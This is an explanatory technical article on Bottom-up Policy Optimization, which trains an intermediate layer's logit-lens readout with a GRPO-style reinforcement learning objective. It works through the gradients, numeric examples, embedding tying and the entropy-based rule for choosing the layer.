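# Reinforcement learning on the intermediate layers of language models: gains, risks and measurement

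## What does it mean to train a language model on a middle layer's output?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something grades the result, and training makes well-graded behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, and heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model writes several answers to a question, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make right answers more likely.

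A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and its words come from probabilities that only the last layer produces. Standard methods therefore score and adjust the last layer's output. Since late 2025, a few research groups have instead computed word probabilities from a layer partway up the stack and applied the reinforcement learning objective there. The main example is BuPO, the method introduced in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

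### One token's path through the model

Language models process and generate tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers. Suppose its input ends with "We train GPT-3, an aut" and the next token should be "oregressive". GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, like most current language models, so the computation at each position can use information only from that position and earlier ones.

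The model first looks up "aut" in an embedding matrix, which gives a vector of 1,600 numbers. Each layer then changes this vector twice. An attention module brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, which is how "GPT-3" can affect what follows "aut". A feed-forward network then works on this one position alone. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each reads a normalized (rescaled) copy of it, computes an output of the same length, and adds that output on. Writing $h^l$ for the vector after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $f^l$ for what attention and the feed-forward network add there,

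$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + f^l).$$

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and the value of that sum after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. The sum can therefore be split at any layer. For example, the last hidden state equals the hidden state after layer 6 plus the outputs of all the layers above it.

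At the top, the model normalizes the last hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The product is one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In symbols, with LN for the final normalization and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix,

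$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^L)\,W_U\big).$$

The model draws a token at random from $P$, appends it to the text and starts again.

The standard measure of how spread out such a distribution is is called entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. BuPO uses this measure. If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is $\log 4$, about 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it falls to about 0.17. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 when the probability is spread evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary.

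### Applying the last step early

Every layer's hidden state has the same length, so the unembedding matrix can be applied to any layer, including those before the last. In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, applied it to the intermediate layers and named the technique the "logit lens" in the post *interpreting GPT*. The resulting distribution over tokens is the layer's readout.

For GPT-2, the readouts made a surprising amount of sense, though the earliest layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave shallow guesses, words of roughly the right kind, and the layers after those gave better ones. After "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". In many cases the readout was close to the model's final distribution well before the last layer.

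A model's middle layers do not have to be readable through the unembedding matrix. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information and write the same text, but the unembedding matrix would turn its middle layers into gibberish. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 is not like that. The first is that each layer adds to a running sum, which tends to stay in the same coordinates unless something changes them. The second is that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors many small changes over a few big ones.

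Some models don't follow these tendencies. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token. They also measured the readout's bias toward some vocabulary items in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing the average readout with the final distribution. The difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model is 0.0068 bits.

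Their explanation follows from the sum above. Applying the unembedding matrix at layer 6 amounts to assuming that all the later layers add zero. If they add something with a nonzero average, the model may have come to rely on that average as a constant, which the early readout lacks. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues address these problems with the "tuned lens", a small learned correction for each layer (a matrix and an offset), which they fit to make the readout match the final distribution as closely as possible.

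Early layers are the hardest to read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that very common tokens dominate the top ranks there, and that rarer tokens that fit the context displace them in later layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers' readouts, partly because earlier hidden states aren't trained to be read this way. A layer can also hold information that its readout doesn't show. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that called for repeating the word "plasma", the word rose to the top only in the last layers. The model must have carried enough information to copy the word all along, in a form that the unembedding matrix did not pick up. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

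A middle layer's readout is a well-defined distribution, but ordinary training doesn't require it to be a good one. BuPO uses it anyway, without a learned correction, and omits the final normalization that the logit lens keeps.

### Rewards, advantages and the GRPO objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the last layer's distribution $P$, called the final policy here. A reward is a number that measures how good the outcome was. The aim is to raise the expected reward of a whole answer, which is difficult because neither the random choice of tokens nor the grading is differentiable.

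The usual way around this is an identity from the early 1990s, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, take as the root of all the later methods. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward therefore becomes an average over sampled answers:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big],$$

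where $q$ is the question, $o_t$ the answer's $t$-th token, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, and $R$ the reward. In practice: sample answers, grade them, and raise the log-probability of every token in an answer in proportion to its grade. The grader can be any program at all.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a checking function, rather than a learned model of human preferences, assigns the reward. The function might compare the final answer with a known solution or run a unit test, and the reward is typically 1 or 0.

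Raw rewards make a noisy signal. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer to a trivial question gets the same push as a correct answer to one that the model nearly always fails. The fix is to subtract a baseline, the reward one would expect on that question anyway, and to weight the update by the difference, the advantage. (The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. Probabilities always sum to one, so a push of equal weight on every possible token cancels out.) Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

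$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Take a group of eight, the size that Tan and colleagues use, with two correct answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The eight sum to zero. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages slightly.)

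Three properties of this formula matter when sending its output to a new place in the network. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a flawed step in a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets full credit, as *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) points out. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the advantages in lopsided groups. A lone correct answer among eight scores +2.65, while each correct answer in an even split scores +1. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this inflation among GRPO's biases.

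One more complication comes from reusing data. Sampling long answers is expensive, so trainers take several optimizer steps on each batch; Tan and colleagues take 16. After the first of those steps, the policy that the optimizer is changing is no longer the policy that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

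$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}.$$

Weighting by this ratio approximates an update on fresh samples, but the approximation gets worse as the two policies move apart. GRPO therefore clips the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ in the BuPO experiments. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

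$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right].$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. Suppose a token in a correct answer had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. Once training raises that to 0.12, the ratio reaches 1.2 and the objective becomes flat, so the token supplies no further gradient until the next batch. For a token in a wrong answer that also started at 0.10, the gradient stops when the probability falls to 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if other updates have lowered the probability of a token in a correct answer, that token still supplies a gradient to raise it. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, but Tan and colleagues omit this penalty.

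### Where the loss attaches

This objective has no separate term for any layer. The only quantity in it that depends on the current weights is the final policy, $\pi_\theta$. The lower layers learn through back-propagation, which calculates from the top layer down how a small change in each weight would alter the final distribution. Part of the gradient passes straight down the residual sum without going through the modules in between. But in a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-4B, one of those that Tan and colleagues train, the gradient that reaches layer 6 is always computed from a distribution that forms only after thirty more layers have added their outputs.

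The newer methods compute $\pi$ from an earlier hidden state and apply the loss to that. If the loss is on layer 6's readout, training adjusts layer 6 so that its hidden state, multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix, gives more probability to the tokens of correct answers. Tan and colleagues use the chain rule to show that the gradient then reaches layers 1 to 6 and the unembedding matrix, and is exactly zero for layers 7 to 36. The weights of those upper layers don't change, but their behavior does, because training has changed both the hidden states they receive and the matrix that reads out their result.

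BuPO trains one chosen layer's readout this way for the first 20 or 30 steps, then switches to ordinary GRPO for the rest of the run.

The other methods train looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before emitting each token, so a readout can be taken after every pass. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) spreads the reward for a correct answer over the readouts of all the passes. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives each pass its own reward, based on how well its readout predicts the next token of an existing text. The related *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses no rewards and trains an intermediate pass's readout to match the last pass's.

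## How is the reward signal applied to a hidden layer?

The first phase of BuPO is ordinary GRPO, except that the token probabilities in the objective come from a chosen hidden layer instead of the last one.

### One step of the first phase

Let $u_v$ be token $v$'s vector in the unembedding matrix, and let $h^l_t$ be the hidden state after layer $l$ at the position where the model predicts the answer's $t$-th token. The readout of that layer, with no final normalization, is the internal layer policy:

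$$\pi^l(v \mid q, o_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(h^l_t \cdot u_v)}{\sum_w \exp(h^l_t \cdot u_w)}.$$

Tan and colleagues train it as follows.

1. Draw a batch of questions and sample eight answers to each from the final policy.
2. Grade the answers and compute each one's advantage within its group of eight.
3. Run the answers back through the model and record the probability that the chosen layer's readout gives to each token in them.
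4. Adjust the weights to raise the objective below, which compares the layer's current probabilities with the recorded ones.

The objective is Internal Policy Alignment, or IPA (Tan and colleagues also use the name InterGRPO):

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{IPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\hat r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\hat r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right], \qquad \hat r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi^l_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi^l_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}.$$

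This is the GRPO objective with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. Both probabilities in the ratio come from the hidden layer, one from before the current round of updates and one from after.

Suppose the final policy gave a token probability 0.6 when writing an answer, and layer 6's readout gives the same token 0.001. If the answer was correct, IPA raises the readout's probability, and the clip stops the increase at 0.0012. The calculation doesn't use the 0.6. The clip therefore limits how far one batch can move the layer's readout, but nothing in the objective limits how far the final policy moves as a side effect. In ordinary GRPO, the clipped policy is also the one that writes the answers.

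The whole method is a switch between two objectives, where $s$ is the current training step and $s_{\text{inter}}$ the length of the first phase:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{BuPO}} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{J}_{\text{IPA}}(\pi_\theta, \pi^l) & \text{if } s \le s_{\text{inter}},\\ \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\pi_\theta) & \text{if } s > s_{\text{inter}}.\end{cases}$$

There is no gradual blending. The IPA loss disappears at the switch, and from then on the hidden layer's readout plays no part in training. (Taken literally, the published pseudocode counts steps from zero and so runs one IPA step more than $s_{\text{inter}}$.)

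### The schedule and the settings

The training problems come from DeepMath-103K, a large collection of difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. Tan and colleagues run the Qwen models in non-thinking mode: the prompt includes an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its worked solution. They use no entropy bonus. Their settings for Qwen3-4B are:

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
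| Training problems | 5,000, drawn at random |
| Questions per step | 128 |
| Answers per question | 8 |
| Total steps | 300 |
| IPA steps | 30 (20 for the other three models) |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
| Maximum context | 9,216 tokens |

The full run draws 128 questions a step, or 38,400 in total, so each of the 5,000 problems comes up seven or eight times. The 30 IPA steps draw 3,840 of these questions, less than one pass through the problems.

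The public code matches this outline. In the repository's instructions, Tan and colleagues describe two script settings, `k` for the layer and `iterative_steps` for the length of the first phase. They modified the model's forward pass to return the intermediate hidden states and added a function to the training code to compute the ratio from layer `k`.

The number of weight updates per step is less clear. The paper's table of settings lists 16 updates per batch and mini-batches of 32. The code builds on verl, an open-source training framework, where a batch of 128 questions with eight answers each yields 1,024 samples. If a mini-batch is 32 questions, one pass through the batch makes 4 updates, and 16 updates would take four passes. If it is 32 answers, one pass makes 32 updates. IPA's 30 "steps" might therefore be 120 updates or 480. The difference matters for reproducing the method, which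 is sensitive to how long this phase lasts.

The framework may also differ from the formula in another way. Documentation derived from verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes a second clip, with a default limit of 3.0, that applies when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. The BuPO objective doesn't include this clip, and Tan and colleagues don't say whether they left it on.

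### The push on the hidden state

The effect of IPA on the chosen layer has a simple form. Dropping the subscripts, the log-probability of a sampled token $o$ is

$$\log \pi^l(o) = h \cdot u_o - \log \sum_w \exp(h \cdot u_w).$$

Differentiate this with respect to $h$. The product $h \cdot u_o$ contributes $u_o$. The log of the sum contributes every token's vector weighted by that token's probability, which is the mean unembedding vector under the layer's readout, $\bar u^l = \sum_v \pi^l(v)\,u_v$. The objective contains the ratio instead of the log-probability, and the gradient of the ratio is the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability. So until the clip takes effect, one token contributes

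$$\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\ \hat r_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\,\big(u_o - \bar u^l\big).$$

For a correct answer, the update moves the hidden state toward $u_o$, the vector of the token the model wrote, and away from $\bar u^l$, the average of all token vectors weighted by the layer's current predicted probabilities. For a wrong answer, the direction reverses. If the layer already gives the token nearly all the probability, $\bar u^l$ is nearly equal to $u_o$ and the hidden state barely moves.

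Take a vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding vectors $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(-1,0)$, and a hidden state of $(1,0)$. The logits are 1, 0 and −1, which makes the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the mean vector is $(0.575,\ 0.245)$. Now suppose that the final policy wrote B, in an answer with advantage +1. Leaving out the averaging factor, the push is

$$(0,1) - (0.575,\ 0.245) = (-0.575,\ 0.755).$$

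A step of 0.5 in that direction moves the hidden state to $(0.712,\ 0.378)$. The logits become 0.712, 0.378 and −0.712, and B's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.366.

The ratio is now 1.49, past the clip's upper limit of 1.2, so B supplies no more gradient from this batch unless its ratio falls back below the limit. A step of about 0.21 would have brought the ratio to the limit. C's probability also rises, from 0.090 to 0.123, even though the model never wrote C, because the step moves the hidden state away from A's vector and C's vector points in exactly the opposite direction.

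Real training adjusts the weights, not the hidden state. At a learning rate of 1e-6, a single update changes the hidden state much less than this, but in the same direction.

### How this differs from GRPO's gradient at the same layer

Ordinary GRPO also sends a gradient to layer 6, by a longer route. For the token at the same position, it is proportional to

$$(I + J)^\top N^\top \big(u_o - \bar u\big),$$

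where $\bar u$ is the mean unembedding vector under the final policy, $N$ is the derivative of the final normalization, and $J$ measures how the combined output of all the layers above responds to a small change in $h^l$. The $I$ is the part that passes straight down the residual stream. IPA drops $J$ and $N$, and replaces the final policy's mean with the layer's own. In effect it trains the layer as if nothing came after it.

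IPA also drops a contribution that the expression above leaves out. In the layers above $l$, attention at later positions can draw on the hidden state at the current position, so GRPO gives that hidden state credit for helping to predict much later tokens. IPA uses the output of layer $l$ at each position only to predict the next token. If layer 6 adds a feature that layer 20 would use fifty tokens later, IPA gives the feature no credit for that use and may remove it if it interferes with next-token prediction. The layers below $l$ are less affected, because attention within the first $l$ layers still carries gradient back from later tokens.

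In a transformer, the middle layers prepare information as well as predict the next word, but the IPA objective covers only the prediction. This seems to be the main theoretical reason for caution about the method.

### Answers from a different policy

IPA is not quite reinforcement learning with layer 6 as the policy. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), which concerns models that feed hidden states back in as input, explains that standard GRPO assumes the policy gives probabilities over discrete tokens and the sampled answers come from that policy. Its own method, Switch-GRPO, computes ratios only at positions where the model writes text, because a hidden state that the model feeds back has no probability. An internal layer policy meets the first assumption, since it gives probabilities over tokens, but BuPO doesn't meet the second, because the answers come from the final policy.

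If layer 6 were the policy, its expected reward would be the average grade of the answers it wrote by itself. To estimate the gradient of that reward from the final policy's answers, we would have to weight each answer by its probability under layer 6 divided by its probability under the final policy. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so if layer 6 gave each token a tenth of the probability that the final policy did, the weight for a 100-token answer would be $10^{-100}$.

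IPA's ratio compares the layer with its own earlier version, so it does not correct for the source of the answers, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of the paper. Sampling from the layer instead would hardly have worked, because an early layer's readout would very probably write gibberish, all eight answers would be wrong, and every advantage would be zero.

The two gradients can differ completely. Suppose a solution has reached a point where it will succeed whatever the next token is, so every possible next token has an advantage of +1. No change to the layer's readout at this point could raise the expected reward, so the true policy gradient is zero.

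To see what IPA does there, return to the three tokens and suppose that the layers above add $(-1,\ 2.08)$. The final hidden state is then $(0,\ 2.08)$, and the final policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 (ignoring the final normalization). The mean unembedding vector under the final policy is $(0,\ 0.8)$. Averaged over the tokens that the final policy would write, IPA's push is

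$$(0,\ 0.8) - (0.575,\ 0.245) = (-0.575,\ 0.555).$$

The layer moves toward the final policy's preference for B, even though B is no better than the alternatives.

### Reward and imitation

That example isolates one of two components in the update. Fix a question and a partial answer, and let $A(o)$ be the average advantage of the answers that continue with token $o$. The token comes from the final policy $\pi$. On the first update of each batch, when the ratio is 1, the expected push on the hidden state (again without the averaging factor) is

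$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[A(o)\,(u_o - \bar u^l)\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(A(o),\,u_o\big)}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{\bar A\,\big(\bar u - \bar u^l\big)}_{\text{imitation}},$$

where $\bar A$ is the average of $A(o)$ over the next tokens. This follows from writing the average of a product as the covariance plus the product of the averages.

The covariance points toward the vectors of tokens that lead to better results than the alternatives at the same point. It doesn't depend on the layer's own predictions. GRPO sends the same vector to the normalized final hidden state, because there $\bar u^l$ becomes $\bar u$ and the imitation term drops out. So IPA, in part, takes the learning signal from the top of the network and applies it directly at layer 6.

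The imitation term is distillation, which trains one distribution to match another. The vector $\bar u - \bar u^l$ is the gradient for fitting the layer's readout to the final policy. The average advantage $\bar A$ multiplies this gradient and can be negative, so the readout moves toward the final policy when the partial answer is likely to succeed and away from it when the partial answer is likely to fail.

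Which component is larger depends on the position in the answer. The covariance matters at forks, where the choice of the next token changes the chance of success. Suppose that in the three-token example only A leads to a correct answer. With the final policy's probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the standardized advantages are +3 for A and −1/3 for B and C. They average to zero, so the imitation term vanishes. The push is $(0.333,\ -0.267)$, toward A and away from B, the final policy's most likely token.

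Elsewhere the imitation term dominates. When the model is halfway through a word or copying a number from the line above, the final policy gives almost all its probability to one token. The advantage then can't vary much with the choice of token, so the covariance is close to zero. The covariance is also close to zero late in an answer, once the result is more or less settled. The imitation term is larger the more the layer's readout differs from the final policy, so it should be large at layer 6 of a 36-layer model and small just below the top.

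Much of the imitation in IPA cancels across the group, so it would be wrong to call IPA mostly distillation. The objective averages over the tokens in each answer, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If imitating a correct answer and imitating a wrong one would change the weights in the same way on average, as they might for ordinary grammar and notation, the positive and negative contributions cancel. The remaining update comes from differences between the text of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. The cancellation is exact only on the first update of a batch, because after that the ratios differ from 1 and the clip removes some tokens but not others.

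### Deep supervision and early exits

Training a middle layer on the output target is an older idea. Deep supervision, which became popular for image classifiers in the 2010s, attaches small classifiers to one or more middle layers and adds their losses to the loss at the output layer. Early-exit training uses similar losses so that the network can stop partway on easy inputs and save computation.

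If every advantage were +1, IPA's first update on each batch would be identical to early-exit training on the model's own answers. IPA adds negative advantages, which lower the probability of every token in a below-average answer, whereas a supervised loss only raises the probability of the target token.

BuPO also differs from deep supervision in its schedule. Deep supervision normally keeps a loss on the final output throughout training, so the layers above the middle layer adapt as it changes, and the loss rises if the final output gets worse. BuPO's first phase has no such loss. The final policy's answers still determine the rewards, but no gradient term preserves that policy.

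Like the imitation term, the tuned lens brings a middle layer's readout closer to the final distribution, but it does so with a separate correction and keeps the model's own weights fixed. BuPO has no such correction, so the layer's own output has to move into the coordinates of the unembedding matrix. An early-exit model needs this alignment because it will use the middle layer's predictions. BuPO never uses those predictions after the switch, so any benefit has to come from the change's effect on the layers above.

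### Which weights move

The IPA gradient reaches the input embeddings, layers 1 to $l$, and the unembedding matrix. The internal layer policy skips the final normalization, so the normalization's weights get no gradient.

The share of the network trained this way varies a lot between the models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, and BuPO trains layer 6 in each, so the 30 layers above it keep their weights during the first phase. The other two models are from the OctoThinker family. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes these as Llama models with a long additional stage of pre-training, meant to fix Llama's tendency to answer too early and repeat itself under reinforcement learning. BuPO trains layer 27 of 28 in the 3B model and layer 31 of 32 in the 8B model, so only the last layer stays fixed and "bottom-up" is not a very accurate description.

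A change in the hidden state still reaches the final policy through the fixed layers. In the three-token example, the step of 0.5 moved the hidden state by $(-0.288,\ 0.378)$. If the layers above still add $(-1,\ 2.08)$, the final hidden state shifts by the same amount, and the final policy's probability for B rises from 0.80 to 0.85. In a real model, what these layers add will change because it depends on their input, so the final policy might improve by more or less than this, or get worse.

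The unembedding matrix is a second route from the hidden layer to the final policy. The gradient for token $v$'s vector is

$$\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\ \hat r_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=o] - \pi^l(v)\big)\,h^l_t,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=o]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. Every token in the vocabulary gets some push, including those that appear nowhere in the answer, and Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens. All the pushes lie along $h^l_t$, the hidden state of the layer under training. But the final policy multiplies the same vectors by a different hidden state, the one at the top.

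Updating the unembedding vectors can help at the hidden layer but hurt at the top. If the same step of 0.5 in the example also updates the three unembedding vectors, B's probability at the hidden layer reaches 0.478 instead of 0.366, but at the top it reaches only 0.83 instead of 0.85. This is because B's vector has grown in the direction $(1,0)$, where the layer's hidden state points, while the final hidden state now points slightly the other way.

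### Shared embeddings

Developers sometimes use one matrix for both the input embedding and the unembedding, mainly to save parameters. They call this weight tying. In a tied model, updating a token's unembedding vector also changes the input to layer 1 whenever that token appears in the text. In an untied model, the input vectors change only through back-propagation, and only for tokens in the batch.

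According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models share the two matrices, and the 8B, 14B and 32B models don't. The two Qwen models in the BuPO experiments therefore differ in this respect, and the two Llama-based models appear to as well. The smaller OctoThinker is based on Llama 3.2 3B, which has shared embeddings according to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card. Tan and colleagues give the base of the larger one as an 8B Llama 3.2 model, but Meta's card has no text model of that size, so they presumably mean Llama 3.1 8B. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists that model's embeddings as untied.

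| Model | Layer trained by IPA | Input and output embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 of 36 | Shared |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 36 | Separate |
| OctoThinker-3B | 27 of 28 | Shared (from its base model) |
| OctoThinker-8B | 31 of 32 | Separate (from its presumed base model) |

Some evidence suggests that sharing one matrix between the input and output embeddings puts early layers at a disadvantage from the start. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix (average cosine similarity 0.719) more than its input matrix (0.525). Gradients from the output side dominate early in pre-training, and scaling up the input-side gradients reduced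 the bias.

Lopardo and colleagues also applied the tuned lens to both versions. At the input, the corrected readout was about 9.2 bits from the final distribution in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed gradually over the following layers. They saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but those two models also differ in size, which confounds the comparison.

For BuPO, this suggests that layer 6 starts further from the final policy in Qwen3-4B than in Qwen3-8B, which would make the imitation term larger. IPA also adds more output-side gradient to a matrix already biased toward the output. This is a conjecture, since Lopardo and colleagues studied pre-training from scratch, and a few dozen steps at a learning rate of 1e-6 may barely change the matrix. Ordinary GRPO also sends output gradients into a shared matrix, but it uses the final hidden state instead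 of layer 6's.

Comparing the two Qwen models can't settle the question, because they also differ in size and in the number of IPA steps. Freezing the unembedding matrix during the first phase would be a cleaner test. Layers 1 to 6 would still learn from the hidden-layer objective, but the final policy could change only through the hidden states those layers pass to later layers.

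## How is the layer chosen, and what does its entropy measure?

BuPO requires choosing a hidden layer in advance, and the choice can make a large difference to the final score. Tan and colleagues choose the layer using measurements of how entropy changes through the network, which they interpret as stages of reasoning. These measurements are hard to interpret because they depend on the length of the hidden vectors as well as on what those vectors predict.

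### Entropy from the bottom to the top

Tan and colleagues test twelve models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For every token in the models' answers, they compute the entropy of each layer's readout, again without the final normalization, and then average over tokens. They report similar patterns on other kinds of questions.

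Entropy is generally high in the early layers and close to zero at the top, but model families differ in where it falls. In Qwen3 it falls gradually over many layers. In Llama it stays high until the last three layers, then drops sharply. In DeepSeek-Math-7B it falls mostly in the middle layers.

Tan and colleagues call the high-entropy layers exploratory. They suggest that Qwen3's gradual narrowing resembles human reasoning and may explain why Qwen3 learns so well from further training. On this view, Llama's late collapse fits with its weaker response to reinforcement learning.

 

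The OctoThinker models count against this explanation. Their extra pre-training made them respond better to reinforcement learning than ordinary Llama models, but Tan and colleagues find that it barely changed the entropy pattern.

The word "exploration" can also mislead here. In reinforcement learning it usually means trying varied actions to find out which ones earn a reward. BuPO never samples a token from layer 6, so a broad readout there doesn't make the model try anything. The layer might represent many possible continuations, or it might hold specific information in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode, as GPT-2 did with the word "plasma".

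### Entropy change and the boundary layer

To choose a layer, Tan and colleagues look at the attention and feed-forward modules separately. For any vector $x$, write $\mathcal{H}(x)$ for the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_U)$. With $a^l$ and $f^l$ again standing for what the two modules add at layer $l$, the entropy changes are

$$\Delta H^l_{\text{ATTN}} = \mathcal{H}(a^l) - \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{l-1})\big), \qquad \Delta H^l_{\text{FFN}} = \mathcal{H}(f^l) - \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{l-1}+a^l)\big).$$

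Each formula compares a module's input with its output, which is only what the module adds to the residual stream. A positive value means that this contribution, read by itself, is more spread out than the input was, not that the layer's full readout became broader.

For the feed-forward modules of Qwen3-4B, the changes fall into three regions:

| Layers | Feed-forward entropy change | Name given by Tan and colleagues |
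| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | Positive | Exploration |
| 7–26 | About zero | Integration |
| 27–36 | Negative | Convergence |

In Llama, the feed-forward change is positive at almost every layer and turns negative only at the end. The attention change is positive throughout Qwen3, weakly positive in Llama, and negative throughout Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

BuPO trains the boundary layer, the last layer where $\Delta H^l_{\text{FFN}}$ is positive. This is layer 6 in both Qwen models. The rationale is that predictions form gradually from the lower layers up, so training should improve the lower layers first.

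That reasoning doesn't carry over to the OctoThinker models, where the feed-forward change stays positive nearly to the top, so the rule selects the second-to-last layer. The paper numbers these layers 27 and 31 in one place and 26 and 30 in another. Counting from zero instead of one would explain the difference, but the instructions for the public code describe the setting only as a layer index, which could start from either.

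The rule could be fragile in other models. Where the feed-forward change stays close to zero across a long middle region, as in Qwen3-4B, a slightly positive value at layer 20 would move the boundary up by fourteen layers. In DeepSeek-Math-7B the change is consistently negative, so the rule may have no layer to select.

A separate measurement, the cosine similarity between a module's output and the residual stream it is added to, gives some support for the three regions. In the Qwen models, Tan and colleagues find that the feed-forward output is roughly perpendicular to the stream in the lower layers (similarity near zero), opposed to it in the middle (negative) and aligned with it near the top (positive). Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so this result avoids the main problem with the entropy measurements. It suggests that feed-forward modules do different things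 at different depths, but not that the lowest ones explore.

### How much the choice matters

Tan and colleagues tested the rule by running BuPO on other layers. On Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer made little difference. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 58.51% for layer 6, 57.98% for layer 26 and 58.34% for layer 35, the second-to-last.

In an earlier version of the paper, layer 26 scored 59.68%, which made it the best of the three layers instead of the worst. Tan and colleagues linked that strong result to a jump in entropy during training. The 1.7-point revision is about three times the gap between the best and worst layers in the current version, so the ranking on this model means very little.

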